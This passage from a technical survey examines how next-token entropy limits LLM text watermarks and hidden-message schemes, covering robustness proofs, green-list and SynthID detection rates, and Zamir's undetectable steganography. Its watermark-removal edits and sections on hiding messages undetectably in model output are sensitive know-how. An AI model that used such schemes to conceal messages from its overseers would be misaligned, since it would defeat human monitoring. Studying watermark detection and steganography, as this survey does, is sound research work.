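Golowich and Moitra let the attacker choose the edits, including insertions and deletions. In their code, each symbol stands for a position in a binary codeword. If a symbol for position 5 appears anywhere in the text, the fifth bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The order of the symbols doesn't matter, so an insertion or deletion changes at most one bit and a substitution at most two. The code can survive edits to almost all of its symbols.

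The difficulty lies in getting the model to write the right symbols. The code needs at least as many different symbols as its binary codeword has positions, and a token with 1 bit of entropy offers only a few likely candidates, which will rarely include the right one. The watermark therefore requires a window of ℓ tokens to carry

S ≥ (6αℓ + 8n) × log₂ V

bits, where V is the size of the vocabulary, n is again the codeword length, and α is a constant. Since log₂ V is the highest possible entropy per token, a long window must average at least a fraction 6α of the maximum.

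Embedding uses up most of the code's tolerance. If an attacker edits a share p of the tokens, the theorem needs a code that survives edits to a share 1 − α/8 + 3p/α of its symbols. That share must be less than 1, so p must be below α²/24. The largest useful α is about 1/6, for text with maximum entropy throughout. At that value, the theorem covers fewer than one edit in 864 tokens. At 1 bit per token out of a possible 17, it covers about four edits per million tokens. In their summary of earlier work, Mazor and colleagues list this scheme as tolerating nearly all edits, but that tolerance belongs to the code rather than the watermark.

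The theorem also requires a vocabulary of at least (8A/α)^(2/α) tokens, where A is the number of symbols in the code. With α = 1/6 and only 1,000 symbols, that is more than 10⁵⁶ tokens. Golowich and Moitra suggest treating groups of consecutive tokens as single "mega-tokens". Twelve GPT-4 tokens would give enough combinations, but if every group had a fixed length, one inserted token would shift all the later groups. Wang and Shang object that the proof requires the vocabulary to grow with the security parameter, which real vocabularies don't typically do. A tighter proof might improve these figures.

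In return, Golowich and Moitra don't need the random-error assumption. Their cryptographic assumption is also weaker than Christ and Gunn's. They assume that there are keyed functions that look random on random inputs even though each output depends on only a few input bits.

### One bit at a share of the tokens

Mazor and colleagues return to binary codes but use each bit to choose a whole token. A secret hash function assigns 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary. At each position, the software draws two tokens from the model's probabilities. If their hashes differ, it writes the token whose hash matches the codeword bit. Otherwise, it picks one of the two at random. Either way, each draw is equally likely to be written, so the model's probabilities don't change.

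Suppose the written token carries at least 1 bit, so its probability was at most 1/2. The other draw was a different token with probability at least 1/2, and two different tokens have different hashes half the time. The software therefore had a real choice with probability at least 1/4. Counting lucky matches, the token's hash agrees with the codeword bit with probability at least

1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8

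If a share δ of the tokens carry a bit or more, matches exceed one half by at least δ/8 on average.

The entropy condition is almost exactly reading (e). The text must contain a long window where at least a share δ of the tokens each carry 1 bit or more of entropy. One such window is enough, δ can be any positive constant, and the size of the vocabulary doesn't matter. The window must hold many codewords because the software keeps the same hash function for a whole codeword. If the model repeatedly chooses between the same two tokens and both have the same hash, that codeword carries no signal.

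This watermark survives random replacement of any constant fraction of the tokens below half, under essentially the same cryptographic assumptions as Christ and Gunn's. The attacker decides in advance what to replace each token with, such as a synonym, and the occurrences to replace are chosen at random. This is closer to real editing than flipping bits, but it doesn't describe an editor who rewrites the sentences that read badly.

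Deletions remain a problem. Mazor and colleagues can handle random deletions by extending the random-error assumption. They could also use a binary code that resists many chosen substitutions and many random deletions, but nobody has built one yet. For arbitrary edits, they use a 2025 code by Christ, Golowich and others that relies on a less standard assumption, the permuted codes conjecture. An attacker who can make arbitrary edits could aim them all at the one good window, so the window has to make up a constant share of the longest possible output. The share of edits the watermark tolerates also shrinks roughly as δ⁴. With δ = 1/5, their formulas allow at most a few edits per billion tokens.

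In *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) construct binary codes that resist arbitrary edits under Christ and Gunn's assumptions. However, the share of edits these codes tolerate shrinks towards zero as the codewords get longer. Forced tokens cause a constant share of errors, so the stated guarantee doesn't extend to low-entropy text.

| Watermark | What the text needs | Edits it survives | Assumptions |
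|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn, substitutions | Surprisal in proportion to length | Random flips of fewer than half the binary symbols | Strong LPN, or LPN and planted XOR |
| Christ and Gunn, deletions | The same | Random flips, and random deletion of any constant share below 100% | The same, plus random embedding errors |
| Golowich and Moitra | A constant fraction of the maximum entropy, and a very large vocabulary | Any edits to a share of tokens below about α²/24 | Local weak pseudorandom functions |
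| Mazor and colleagues, substitutions | 1 bit or more at a share δ of tokens in a long window | Random replacement of fewer than half the tokens | Strong LPN, or LPN and planted XOR |
| Mazor and colleagues, any edits | The same, in a window that is a constant share of the longest output | Any edits to a tiny share of the tokens, which shrinks roughly as δ⁴ (a few per billion at δ = 1/5) | Permuted codes conjecture |

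### Why one bit per token limits robustness

A better code could not remove every limit in the table. Mazor and colleagues imagine a prompt that makes the model write a sequence of tokens, each "Zero" or "One" with equal probability, so every token has exactly 1 bit of entropy. Two unrelated sequences of this kind agree at about half their positions, so an attacker can usually turn one into the other by changing about half the tokens.

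If each token has two possible values, four tokens can form 16 sequences. Changing at most two tokens can turn the model's text into any of 11 of them, counting the original. For any even length, changing up to half the tokens reaches more than half of all sequences. If the detector still found the watermark in all of these, it would raise a false alarm on more than half of all random sequences. If it missed some, an attacker could remove the watermark. Mazor and colleagues' scheme tolerates random replacement of any constant share of tokens below half, which is therefore the best possible for text like this.

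More entropy per token raises the limit on how many edits a watermark can survive. If each token were a choice among 1,024 equally likely words, unrelated texts would agree at only one position in 1,024, and an attacker would have to change nearly everything. If instead one token in five is a choice between "Zero" and "One" and the rest are forced, an attacker who knows which tokens are open needs to change only about 10 percent of the text.

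### How many tokens carry a bit?

The earlier measurements give a rough idea of δ for one kind of text. In Qwen3-8B's mathematical reasoning, about half of the tokens were nearly forced, so almost none of those could carry a whole bit. About a fifth were at positions with an entropy of roughly 1 bit or more, if Wang and colleagues measured in nats. Not every token at these positions carries a whole bit. If the model gives two options probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, for example, the likelier one carries only 0.74 bits. If half of the tokens at these positions carried at least one bit, they would make up about a tenth of all tokens. Some tokens at other positions would qualify too. However, these shares describe a whole collection of responses, and an individual window could have far fewer qualifying tokens.

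If one token in ten carried at least a bit of entropy, the text would satisfy Mazor and colleagues' theorem, which requires only a positive constant fraction, but the watermark might not be usable. At the guaranteed match rate, and ignoring any contribution from tokens that carry less than a bit, 51.25 percent of the hashes would match the codeword. A detector with three-position checks would then need about 4 billion checks to exceed chance by one standard deviation. If each qualifying token had so much entropy that the two draws almost never coincided, it would need about 64 million, still far more than the number of tokens in any ordinary response.

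## How watermark detection fares on low-entropy text

Developers can detect a watermark in undisguised text from far less text than the formal proofs of detection require. A few hundred tokens of news or fiction are often enough if the developer accepts an occasional false alarm. But detectors still miss many watermarked programs and translations, because the model has few plausible tokens to choose from when it writes them.

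### Green lists and spike entropy

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the watermark that many later studies use as a baseline. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. It multiplies the probability of every green token by a constant, such as 7.4, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Someone with the key can later work out which tokens are green. If G of a text's T tokens are green, its score is

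z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

This score is the number of standard deviations above the one-half expected by chance. With a threshold of 4, about 3 in 100,000 unrelated texts are falsely flagged. The scheme changes the model's probabilities, so it isn't undetectable, but its detector needs neither the model nor the prompt.

The watermark has almost no effect on a forced token. If "Obama" has a probability of 99.9 percent after "Barack", its probability stays above 99 percent after the adjustment, even when "Obama" is red and every alternative is green. Forced tokens are therefore green about half the time, as they are in text without the watermark.

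To predict the score, Kirchenbauer and colleagues define the spike entropy of a list of probabilities:

S = Σ p / (1 + m × p)

The constant m depends on the settings. It is 0.762 when the vocabulary is split into equal halves and the multiplier is 7.4. With that value, eight equally likely tokens have a spike entropy of S = 8 × 0.125 / (1 + 0.762 × 0.125) = 0.913, and two tokens with probabilities of 99 and 1 percent have S = 0.564 + 0.010 = 0.574. Spike entropy approaches 1 when the probability is spread over very many tokens. Its minimum at these settings, when one token is certain, is 0.568 rather than zero.

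Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove that with these settings, the expected number of green tokens is at least 0.881 × T × S, where S is now the average over the text. The last column of the table shows how long a text has to be for this guaranteed average to reach a score of 4, if every token resembles the one in that row:

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Spike entropy | Guaranteed green share | Tokens needed |
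|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight equally likely tokens | 3 | 0.913 | 80.4% | 43 |
| After "The storm reached" | 2 | 0.808 | 71.1% | 90 |
| 99 and 1 percent | 0.081 | 0.574 | 50.6% | about 115,000 |
| One certain token | 0 | 0.568 | 50% | never |

Very high entropy at a single token adds little to green-list detection. A choice among 1,000 equally likely tokens has more than three times as many bits as a choice among eight, but it raises the guaranteed green share only from 80 to 88 percent. In Christ and colleagues' 2023 scheme, a token with 10 bits of surprisal provides ten times as much evidence as a token with 1 bit, whereas the green-list watermark counts every green token equally. The green-list watermark therefore works best when many tokens have moderate entropy, which is closer to reading (e), that a fixed share of tokens each carry some minimum entropy.

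Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the watermark on about 500 continuations of news-like text that the base model OPT-1.3B generated, each 200 tokens long. The average spike entropy was 0.807, almost the same as in the storm example. The theorem guaranteed an average of at least 142 green tokens, and the actual average was 159.5. The detector found 98.4 percent of the texts, including every text in the three quarters with the highest spike entropy. The texts it missed were typically passages that the model had memorised.

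### Ignoring the forced tokens

Forced tokens weaken the score because they add chance variation. Suppose a 200-token program has 20 open tokens, which are green 80 percent of the time, and 180 forced ones, which are green half the time. On average, 106 tokens are green, only 0.85 standard deviations above chance. If the detector counts only the open tokens, 16 of 20 are green, which is 2.7 standard deviations above chance.

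Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, apply this idea to programs. Their method, SWEET, marks and counts only tokens whose next-token entropy is above a threshold. They tested it on Python problems with StarCoder, a model for writing code. For each watermark, they chose the settings that gave the best detection while reducing the share of correct programs by only about a tenth. With a false-alarm rate below 5 percent, the detection rates were:

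| Set of problems | Green lists at every token | SWEET |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 40.2% | 83.5% |
| MBPP | 17.8% | 59.0% |
| DS-1000 | 15.2% | 38.4% |

SWEET has two advantages here. It ignores forced tokens during detection, and it also leaves them alone during writing, which breaks fewer programs and so permits a stronger watermark. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, isolated the first advantage by running different detectors on the same green-list texts. Their own detector doesn't use a threshold. It gives each token a weight w, equal to its spike entropy minus the minimum, and computes

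z = Σ w × (g − 1/2) / (½ × √(Σ w²))

where g is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. A forced token has a weight of zero. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the detection rates were:

| Text | Count every token | Skip low-entropy tokens | Weight by spike entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval programs | 33.1% | 45.5% | 46.6% |
| MBPP programs | 11.5% | 40.9% | 56.7% |
| News | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |

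The detector found the watermark in more than three times as many MBPP programs when it skipped the low-entropy tokens, which is also evidence that the entropy of programs is uneven. If every token in a program had the same entropy, skipping some would only discard evidence of the watermark. On news, the ordinary count was already so accurate that we can learn little about evenness from the comparison.

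Lee and colleagues found that detection improves as the entropy threshold for skipping tokens rises, but then gets worse because too few tokens remain. Many of the high-entropy tokens in their programs were variable names, which anyone can change without breaking the program. After they renamed every variable, the chance that a watermarked program scored higher than a human-written one dropped to about 80 percent.

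### Estimating entropy without the prompt

A detector that skips or weights tokens by entropy needs a language model to estimate that entropy. It also needs the prompt, which it usually doesn't have. If a prompt asks for a function called "is_not_prime", the model writing the program is almost certain to use that name, but a detector run on the program alone would estimate high entropy for it.

Lu and colleagues measured the cost by replacing each MBPP problem with a generic request for a solution. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of watermarked texts that the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. With a false-alarm limit of 5 percent, the scores were:

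| Detector | Original prompt | Generic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Count every token | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| Skip low-entropy tokens | 0.765 | 0.580 |
| Weight by spike entropy | 0.830 | 0.600 |

Without the prompt, the weighted detector kept less than a third of its advantage over the simple count. Estimating entropy with a smaller model seems to be less of a problem. When Lee and colleagues generated programs with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and estimated entropy with the 7-billion version, detection got only slightly worse. However, Meta trained both on the same data, so a less closely related model might do worse. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) estimates entropy without a language model, using parts of speech that the detector can work out from the text.

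The prompt matters even more if it contains the text that the model is asked to rewrite. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase documents while adding a watermark. To test entropy filtering, they used an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to rephrase 100 passages of about 200 tokens from Dickens. They tried several watermarks with many settings, and entropy thresholds from 0 to 2. For each combination of watermark and settings, they checked whether any threshold improved detection by more than 5 percent on at least half of the passages.

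Only some combinations passed, and their typical improvement never exceeded 20 percent. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't worth the extra complexity in most cases. Their detector calculated entropy without the original passage, which may explain part of this result. Many tokens in a paraphrase seem to have high entropy but are predictable when the model is also given the original.

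Filtering out low-entropy tokens made detection worse at every threshold for one method, WaterMax. WaterMax generates several short continuations with the model's ordinary probabilities and keeps the one with the highest watermark score. Fernandez and colleagues explain that this optimises the score of a whole stretch of text, so removing low-entropy tokens discards evidence, and the remaining tokens carry no stronger signal. Even a forced token can contribute, because its score depends on the preceding tokens, which differ between the candidates.

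### Open prompts, large models and high temperatures

Bahri and Wieting tested whether prompts that allow more entropy make watermarks easier to detect. They sorted prompts into fifths by estimated response entropy and measured detection in each. The 5,233 prompts were requests for ideas, pieces of writing, summaries and answers to general questions. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Mistral with 7 billion parameters, sampled at a temperature of 1. The main tests used the first 100 tokens of each response. Half of the test texts were watermarked, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50 percent.

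Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower in the lowest-entropy fifth of texts than in the highest-entropy fifth. In one low-entropy case, it rose from 75 percent to above 95 percent when Bahri and Wieting combined the watermark score with a classifier trained to recognise the model's writing. The classifier performed about equally well at all levels of entropy because it relies on typical features of machine text, not on the random choices made in generating it. The combination helps detection but doesn't increase the entropy available to the watermark.

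The experiment probably understates the difference in ordinary use. Bahri and Wieting prevented the models from stopping before 250 tokens, so even a question such as "Where is Mount Whitney?" got a long response. Normally the answer might be a single sentence that has low entropy and too few tokens for reliable detection.

Fernandez and colleagues found that larger models can be harder to watermark. They had instruction-tuned Llama 3 models rewrite Python programs, using Aaronson's watermark and a top-p of 0.95. The table gives the share of rewritten programs that passed their tests, and the share of those that the detector found with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000:

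| Parameters | Correct, temperature 1 | Detected, temperature 1 | Correct, temperature 1.4 | Detected, temperature 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 59% | 1% | 16% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 81% | 1% | 53% | 13% |
| 8 billion | 92% | 3% | 71% | 29% |
| 70 billion | 92% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1.4, the largest model still wrote correct programs 90 percent of the time, and the detector found none of them. Raising the temperature barely changes the probability of a token that is extremely likely. If one token has a probability of 99.99 percent and a single alternative has the rest, a temperature of 1.4 lowers the first to about 99.9 percent. The programs were short and the model could mostly copy them, so the results don't show that large models have too little entropy for watermarking in general.

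In smaller models, higher entropy often comes with more mistakes. Lee and colleagues also tried a watermark that leaves the probabilities unchanged. At a low temperature, the detector found 8.5 percent of the HumanEval programs, barely above the 5 percent false-alarm rate allowed. At a temperature of 1 without truncation, it found 42.7 percent, but the share of correct programs fell from 33.6 to 19.3 percent.

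### Choosing among whole sentences

A sentence usually has several good translations, and Le and colleagues argue that token-by-token watermarks make poor use of this variety. Their alternative, SeqMark, watermarks whole sentences. It converts each candidate sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a secret key divides the possible embeddings into green and red regions. The model writes candidates until the embedding of one falls in a green region.

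Earlier sentence watermarks work in a similar way, but they tend to put sentences with similar meanings in the same region. All the good translations of a sentence may then be red, so the output is either a bad translation or an unmarked one. SeqMark first samples 50 likely versions of the sentence and subtracts their average embedding from each candidate's. This removes what the versions have in common, so good candidates are more likely to fall on both sides of a boundary.

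Le and colleagues compared the methods on outputs that leave limited freedom. The F1 scores for telling watermarked text from human text were:

| Output | Green lists | SWEET | SeqMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single translated sentences | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Summaries | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Python programs | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The difference was greater for translated paragraphs of 8 to 10 sentences. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, green lists detected 11 percent of them, SWEET 10 percent and SeqMark 100 percent. All three detected between 92 and 94 percent of open-ended news texts.

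SeqMark doesn't add any entropy, because the next-token entropies already include the choice between two translations. It helps by reducing the chance variation around each choice. If a ten-sentence paragraph has one real choice per sentence, a token detector has to find those ten choices among perhaps 200 tokens, while a sentence detector gets ten results that each reflect a choice. If half of the regions are green, ten sentences of unrelated text would all be green only about once in 1,000 times. The success on paragraphs therefore suggests that the model usually had about one bit of choice per sentence, even though very few tokens may have supplied it.

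SeqMark's detector needs the source text because it has to run the model and reproduce the same 50 samples. A version that takes less compute uses a small network to predict the average embedding, but it still needs the source text, and its F1 score on translations was 0.71, compared with 0.80 for the original. SeqMark's watermark may also be easier to remove by paraphrasing, because the method is designed to place similar sentences in different regions.

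### SynthID-Text

Google has used the watermark SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and gives each a pseudorandom value that depends on the key and the preceding tokens. The candidates then compete in a tournament, where the higher value wins each match. In one configuration, the tournament leaves the probability of any single response unchanged. The detector recomputes the values of the winning tokens and averages them.

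A match can affect the result only if its two candidates differ. For two independent draws, the chance of this is

1 − Σ p²

This is 67 percent after "The storm reached" and 2 percent where two tokens have probabilities of 99 and 1 percent. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) reports that entropy correlates strongly with signal strength across several watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities.

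In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. It said the watermark is sparser in factual passages and code, and doesn't apply where only one output is right, such as after "2 + 2 =". The announcement gives no detection rates. In November 2026, Stellman noted in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still couldn't test for the watermark.

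The best available figures are for the open-source version, which Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested in *Watermarks Without Verification*. They used instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, in the configuration that preserves probabilities, on 500 open-ended questions and 364 programming problems, with ten programs per problem. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the detector detected the watermark in 39 percent of prose responses at 200 tokens for both models. At 400 tokens, it did so in 59 percent for Gemma and 56 percent for Llama.

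On code, detection was close to chance. A watermarked program scored higher than an unwatermarked one 55 percent of the time for Gemma and 57 percent for Llama, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Part of the problem was that the programs were short, with fewer than one Gemma program in 100 reaching 200 tokens. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average of the token values, and the trained detector that comes with the open-source version might do better.

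These prose results are much worse than the 98.4 percent that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported for OPT at 200 tokens, but post-training isn't necessarily the reason. The older watermark changes the model's probabilities to get a stronger signal, and the prompts and models were different. Bahri and Wieting also mention post-training as a cause of low entropy, but they tested only instruction-tuned models. Measuring the effect of post-training on detection would require running the same watermark on a base model and its post-trained version, with the same prompts, lengths and sampling settings.

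The programs also provide more direct evidence of low entropy. Nemecek and colleagues generated each program with and without the watermark from the same random seed, and between 25 and 31 percent of the pairs were identical in every character. Where two tokens were equally likely, the two versions would diverge about half the time. Ten such choices would leave only about one pair in 1,000 identical, so many of these programs probably contained no more than a few such choices.

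Deployed watermarks may skip low-entropy text. According to Nemecek and colleagues, no company has disclosed whether it switches its watermark off below some entropy level, or for how much of its output. Even if companies published detection rates for every kind of text, the rates would show only whether a response has enough total entropy, not whether several hundred consecutive tokens were forced.

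## What hidden messages need: enough entropy in every window

A watermark detector makes a single decision, whether the text is watermarked, and can use evidence from the whole text to make it. Recovering a hidden message requires a decision for every bit, so the same text provides much less evidence for each one.

The surprisal of a text limits how long a message it can hide. Suppose someone wants to hide two random bits, one of four equally likely messages, in a model's answer. With a given key, each answer stands for at most one message, so the software can give that answer at most a quarter of the time. If the unmodified model answers "Paris." half the time, anyone who repeats the question often enough will notice the difference. In general, a text that reliably conveys k random bits can appear with a probability of at most 2^(−k). The unmodified model produces a text of S bits of surprisal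 with probability 2^(−S), so the two probabilities can match only if k is at most S.

Zamir treats S as the best that any undetectable scheme can achieve, and *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) likewise uses entropy in bits per token as the upper limit on capacity. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) notes that modern models typically write low-entropy text, which leaves little room for a message.

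### When low entropy endangers secrecy

In older theory, low entropy could also expose the sender. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford (2009) considered messages hidden in any kind of communication, which they treated as a sequence of "documents" such as network packets. They assumed that the sender can sample possible next documents but doesn't know their probabilities.

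Hopper and colleagues state their entropy condition in terms of min-entropy, the surprisal of the most likely option. After "The storm reached", the most likely token in the first section's example has a probability of 1/2, so the min-entropy is 1 bit, even though the entropy is 2 bits. They require that, for some fixed α and β, the next β documents together have a min-entropy of at least α after every possible history. With α = 1 and β = 100, no sequence of the next 100 documents may be more than 50 percent likely, whatever came before. They consider this reasonable because otherwise the sender could reach a point after which nothing she sends carries any information.

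This is stricter than reading (d), that every long enough window holds some minimum amount of entropy, because it covers every text that could occur, not only the one that does. A language model violates the example condition when asked to copy out a page of law. In *Meteor* (2021), Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues call the min-entropy requirements of earlier schemes impractical and one of two main obstacles to hiding messages in realistic text.

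*Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) calculates how much low min-entropy hurts a sender who can only draw samples. In one of the paper's two schemes, the sender and reader both count the documents sent so far. In the other they don't, so a repeated document stands for the same hidden bits each time, and an observer may notice the pattern. The table shows what the paper's formulas give for a 100-bit message with one bit hidden in each document. The observer's advantage is how much more often she suspects a hidden message when there is one than when there isn't.

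| Min-entropy of each document | Observer's advantage, without a count | Chance of losing each bit, with a count |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 4 in 100,000 | 2 in a billion |
| 20 bits | 4% | 2 in a million |
| 10 bits | no guarantee | 0.2% |
| 2 bits | no guarantee | 50% |

Low entropy therefore threatens secrecy in the scheme without a count, but only reliability in the scheme with one. The sender can improve reliability by using an error-correcting code or by treating several documents as one, so that their min-entropies add up.

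High entropy has limited value to such a sender too. Dedić and colleagues prove that the number of samples she needs grows exponentially with the number of bits she hides in each document. A highly secure and reliable scheme that hides 20 bits per document needs at least about 190,000 samples for each one.

A language model removes this obstacle because it gives the probability of every possible next token. The software can follow those probabilities exactly while hiding the message, and where a token is forced, it writes that token. Zamir proves that such a scheme can be undetectable for any model, prompt and message. Under such a scheme, low entropy reduces how much the sender can hide but doesn't reveal that she is hiding something.

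### A minimum for every window

A reader with the same model and prompt as the sender could recompute every probability and skip the forced tokens, so only total surprisal would matter. Zamir instead wants the reader to recover the message from the text and the key alone. Without the prompt, that reader can't tell which stretches were forced, so the spread of entropy across the text becomes important.

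The scheme encodes the message one symbol at a time, and each symbol acts like a small watermark. The decoder scans the text until the evidence for one symbol passes a threshold, then starts afresh on the next. The symbols are 0, 1 and a backspace, which lets the software cancel a mistake.

A forced stretch adds chance variation to this process, which the next symbol has to overcome if the threshold is strict. If the threshold is lenient, chance alone will often push a symbol past it, and two of the three possible symbols are wrong. Each wrong symbol takes a later correct one to undo, so a long forced stretch can use up more text than its own length.

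Zamir therefore sets a minimum for every window. A response is r₀-saturated if every window of r symbols, for every r from r₀ upwards, carries at least

10 × √r × ln r

bits of surprisal. The symbols in a window are the binary ones that encode the tokens, as in the 2023 watermark. The square root again comes from chance variation, and the logarithm allows for the many points at which a wrong symbol could pass the threshold.

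The minimum entropy has to apply to every window, not just to the response as a whole. Suppose a long response contains one token with 40 bits of surprisal and every other token is forced. In principle the response could hide up to 40 bits, and a watermark detector could count all 40 towards its total. But all 40 come while the software is conveying one symbol of the message, or at most a few. Any surplus is wasted once the evidence for that symbol passes the threshold, and the rest of the text has no entropy for conveying the next symbol.

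The window condition rules this out in practice because its minimum is so high. For example, a window of 8,100 symbols must carry at least 8,100 bits. A sampled token almost never carries more than 50 bits, so at least 160 tokens have to contribute.

Zamir says that some such condition appears necessary for technical reasons, but that future work might relax it. Error correction can help with text that has uneven entropy. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) hides a cryptographic signature in the text and uses error correction to get past periods of low entropy, which it describes as a barrier for all earlier watermarks.

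For an r₀-saturated response, the theorem guarantees that the reader correctly recovers an opening part of the message whose average length is at least proportional to

length of the response / r₀

Doubling the length of the response therefore doubles the guaranteed part of the message. However, r₀ has to be large enough for the window with the least entropy. With 15 symbols per token, a single 1,000-token quotation that the model must reproduce exactly raises r₀ above 15,000 for the whole response, even if the rest has high entropy. The scheme may still do well on such a text, since the theorem gives only a lower bound.

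### How long the windows have to be

Suppose surprisal is perfectly even, at h bits per binary symbol. A window of r symbols then carries h × r bits, and it meets the minimum once

√r ≥ 10 × ln r / h

The table solves this for several values of h. It uses 15 symbols per token, as Zamir does for Meta's Llama 2:

| Bits per symbol | Bits per token | Shortest window that meets the minimum | In tokens |
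|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 8,100 symbols | 540 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 million symbols | 141,000 |
| 0.067 | 1 | 5.4 million symbols | 361,000 |
| 0.027 | 0.4 | 44 million symbols | 2.9 million |

The top row is the best possible case, in which the model gives all its tokens equal probability and every symbol is a fair coin flip. The bottom row is closer to the earlier figures for post-trained models on science and mathematics questions. All the rows assume that entropy is spread perfectly evenly, so a real text would need longer windows to make up for stretches with less entropy.

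A response shorter than r₀ meets the condition automatically, because it contains no window long enough to fail. But its length divided by r₀ is less than 1, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

The guaranteed message length also shrinks much faster than the entropy. Between the first two rows, surprisal falls to a tenth, and so does the upper limit on the message length, which is the total surprisal. But r₀ rises about 260-fold, so the guaranteed length falls by a factor of about 260.

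The proof requires even more text, at least 4 million tokens for each message symbol. It has to keep the chance of a wrong symbol below one third, and it bounds that chance by roughly 2/b^0.1, where b is the number of binary symbols allowed for each message symbol. So b must be at least 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, which takes 4 million tokens. Zamir chose the constants to keep the proof simple and notes that the scheme does far better in practice.

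All of this applies to a version of the scheme that uses its key for a single response. To reuse the key, the software has to write a random opening with λ bits of surprisal, as in the 2023 watermark, and then an ordinary watermark so that the reader can tell where the opening ends. Zamir estimates the loss at some multiple of λ bits. But the pseudocode sets the same threshold for this ordinary watermark as the 2023 scheme does. At 1 bit per token and λ = 20, reaching it would take more than 10,000 tokens. Zamir says the scheme could do without this watermark.

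### Does natural language meet the condition?

Zamir argues that natural language easily meets the condition, because its entropy grows in proportion to length, while the minimum grows only slightly faster than the square root of length. The argument holds if every block of a certain size contains at least some fixed amount of surprisal, since combining enough blocks then always produces a window that meets the minimum.

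Whether every block holds that much entropy is an empirical question. The linguistic studies that Zamir cites can't answer it because they report averages. A single page with no entropy would hardly change those averages, but it could greatly increase the r₀ of the response that contains it.

Zamir also writes that the 2023 watermark paper verified the claim empirically, but the published record doesn't contain the evidence. The full version, which Christ and colleagues posted in May 2023, contains no entropy measurements and doesn't cite the linguists. Their 2024 conference version cites the linguists and refers readers to that May 2023 version for experiments on popular language models. The full version's entry in a cryptography archive lists no later revision.

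In slides for a talk, Christ and colleagues show the per-token surprisal of GPT-3.5's responses to two prompts, one asking for an essay and the other for a computer science proof. These examples illustrate how surprisal varies, but two responses are too few to show that long windows with little entropy are rare.

### The test on GPT-2

Zamir also ran an experiment. For each of five response lengths, GPT-2 wrote 100 responses to prompts picked at random from OpenAI's examples, with a lenient threshold of 2 standard deviations. The table gives the average number of message bits recovered, and how much each increase in length added:

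| Response length | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 60 tokens | 80 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message bits recovered | 4.19 | 8.01 | 11.65 | 14.75 | 17.87 |
| Added by the last 20 tokens | 4.19 | 3.82 | 3.64 | 3.10 | 3.12 |

Growth is close to linear, though the last 20 tokens added about a quarter fewer bits than the first 20. Zamir gives no margins of error, so the slowdown could be chance, or it could reflect a fall in entropy after the opening. Either way, the result rules out a steep decline in surprisal per token over this range. If surprisal had fallen in proportion to 1/√n, the curve would have flattened much more.

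The experiment also shows how pessimistic the proof is. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each token takes 16 binary symbols and 100 tokens take 1,600. The scheme recovered nearly 18 bits from those 1,600 symbols, whereas the proof allows 60 million symbols for each symbol of the message. The scheme could still improve a lot. At about 5 bits per token, in line with the GPT-2 measurements described earlier, 100 tokens carry around 500 bits of surprisal, and the scheme used less than 4 percent of them.

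In the published version, Zamir presents this experiment as support for the claim that surprisal grows linearly with length. The support is indirect, because the experiment counted recovered bits rather than surprisal. The experiment also provides little evidence about the condition in the theorem. Even at the highest possible entropy, a window has to reach 8,100 symbols before it can be expected to meet the minimum. The longest responses were a fifth of that length, so they satisfied the condition only because they were too short to violate it.

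Averages over 100 runs also don't show the windows with the least entropy. The average number of recovered bits could rise in a straight line with length even if half of every text had no entropy, as in one of the invented collections in the first section. Testing the condition would require recording each token's surprisal and finding the window with the lowest total in each response.

GPT-2 is also a poor stand-in for current post-trained models. Responses of 100 tokens are too short to include a long quotation, a page of code or a gradual slide into repetition, which are the most likely sources of windows with little or no entropy.

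### One example on a post-trained model

Zamir tried the scheme on a post-trained model, the instruction-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, but reports only one response. That response, an email of about 150 words asking a professor for an easier exam, hides the initials "OZ" in 10 bits. The software used 18 symbols to convey them because four came out wrong and each had to be undone.

The symbols are far from evenly spaced. The email opens with 48 words of polite formula, including "finds you well", before the reader can extract the first symbol. The next five symbols take only 14 words. Both chance and entropy affect these gaps, but a slow start is expected with so many stock phrases in the opening.

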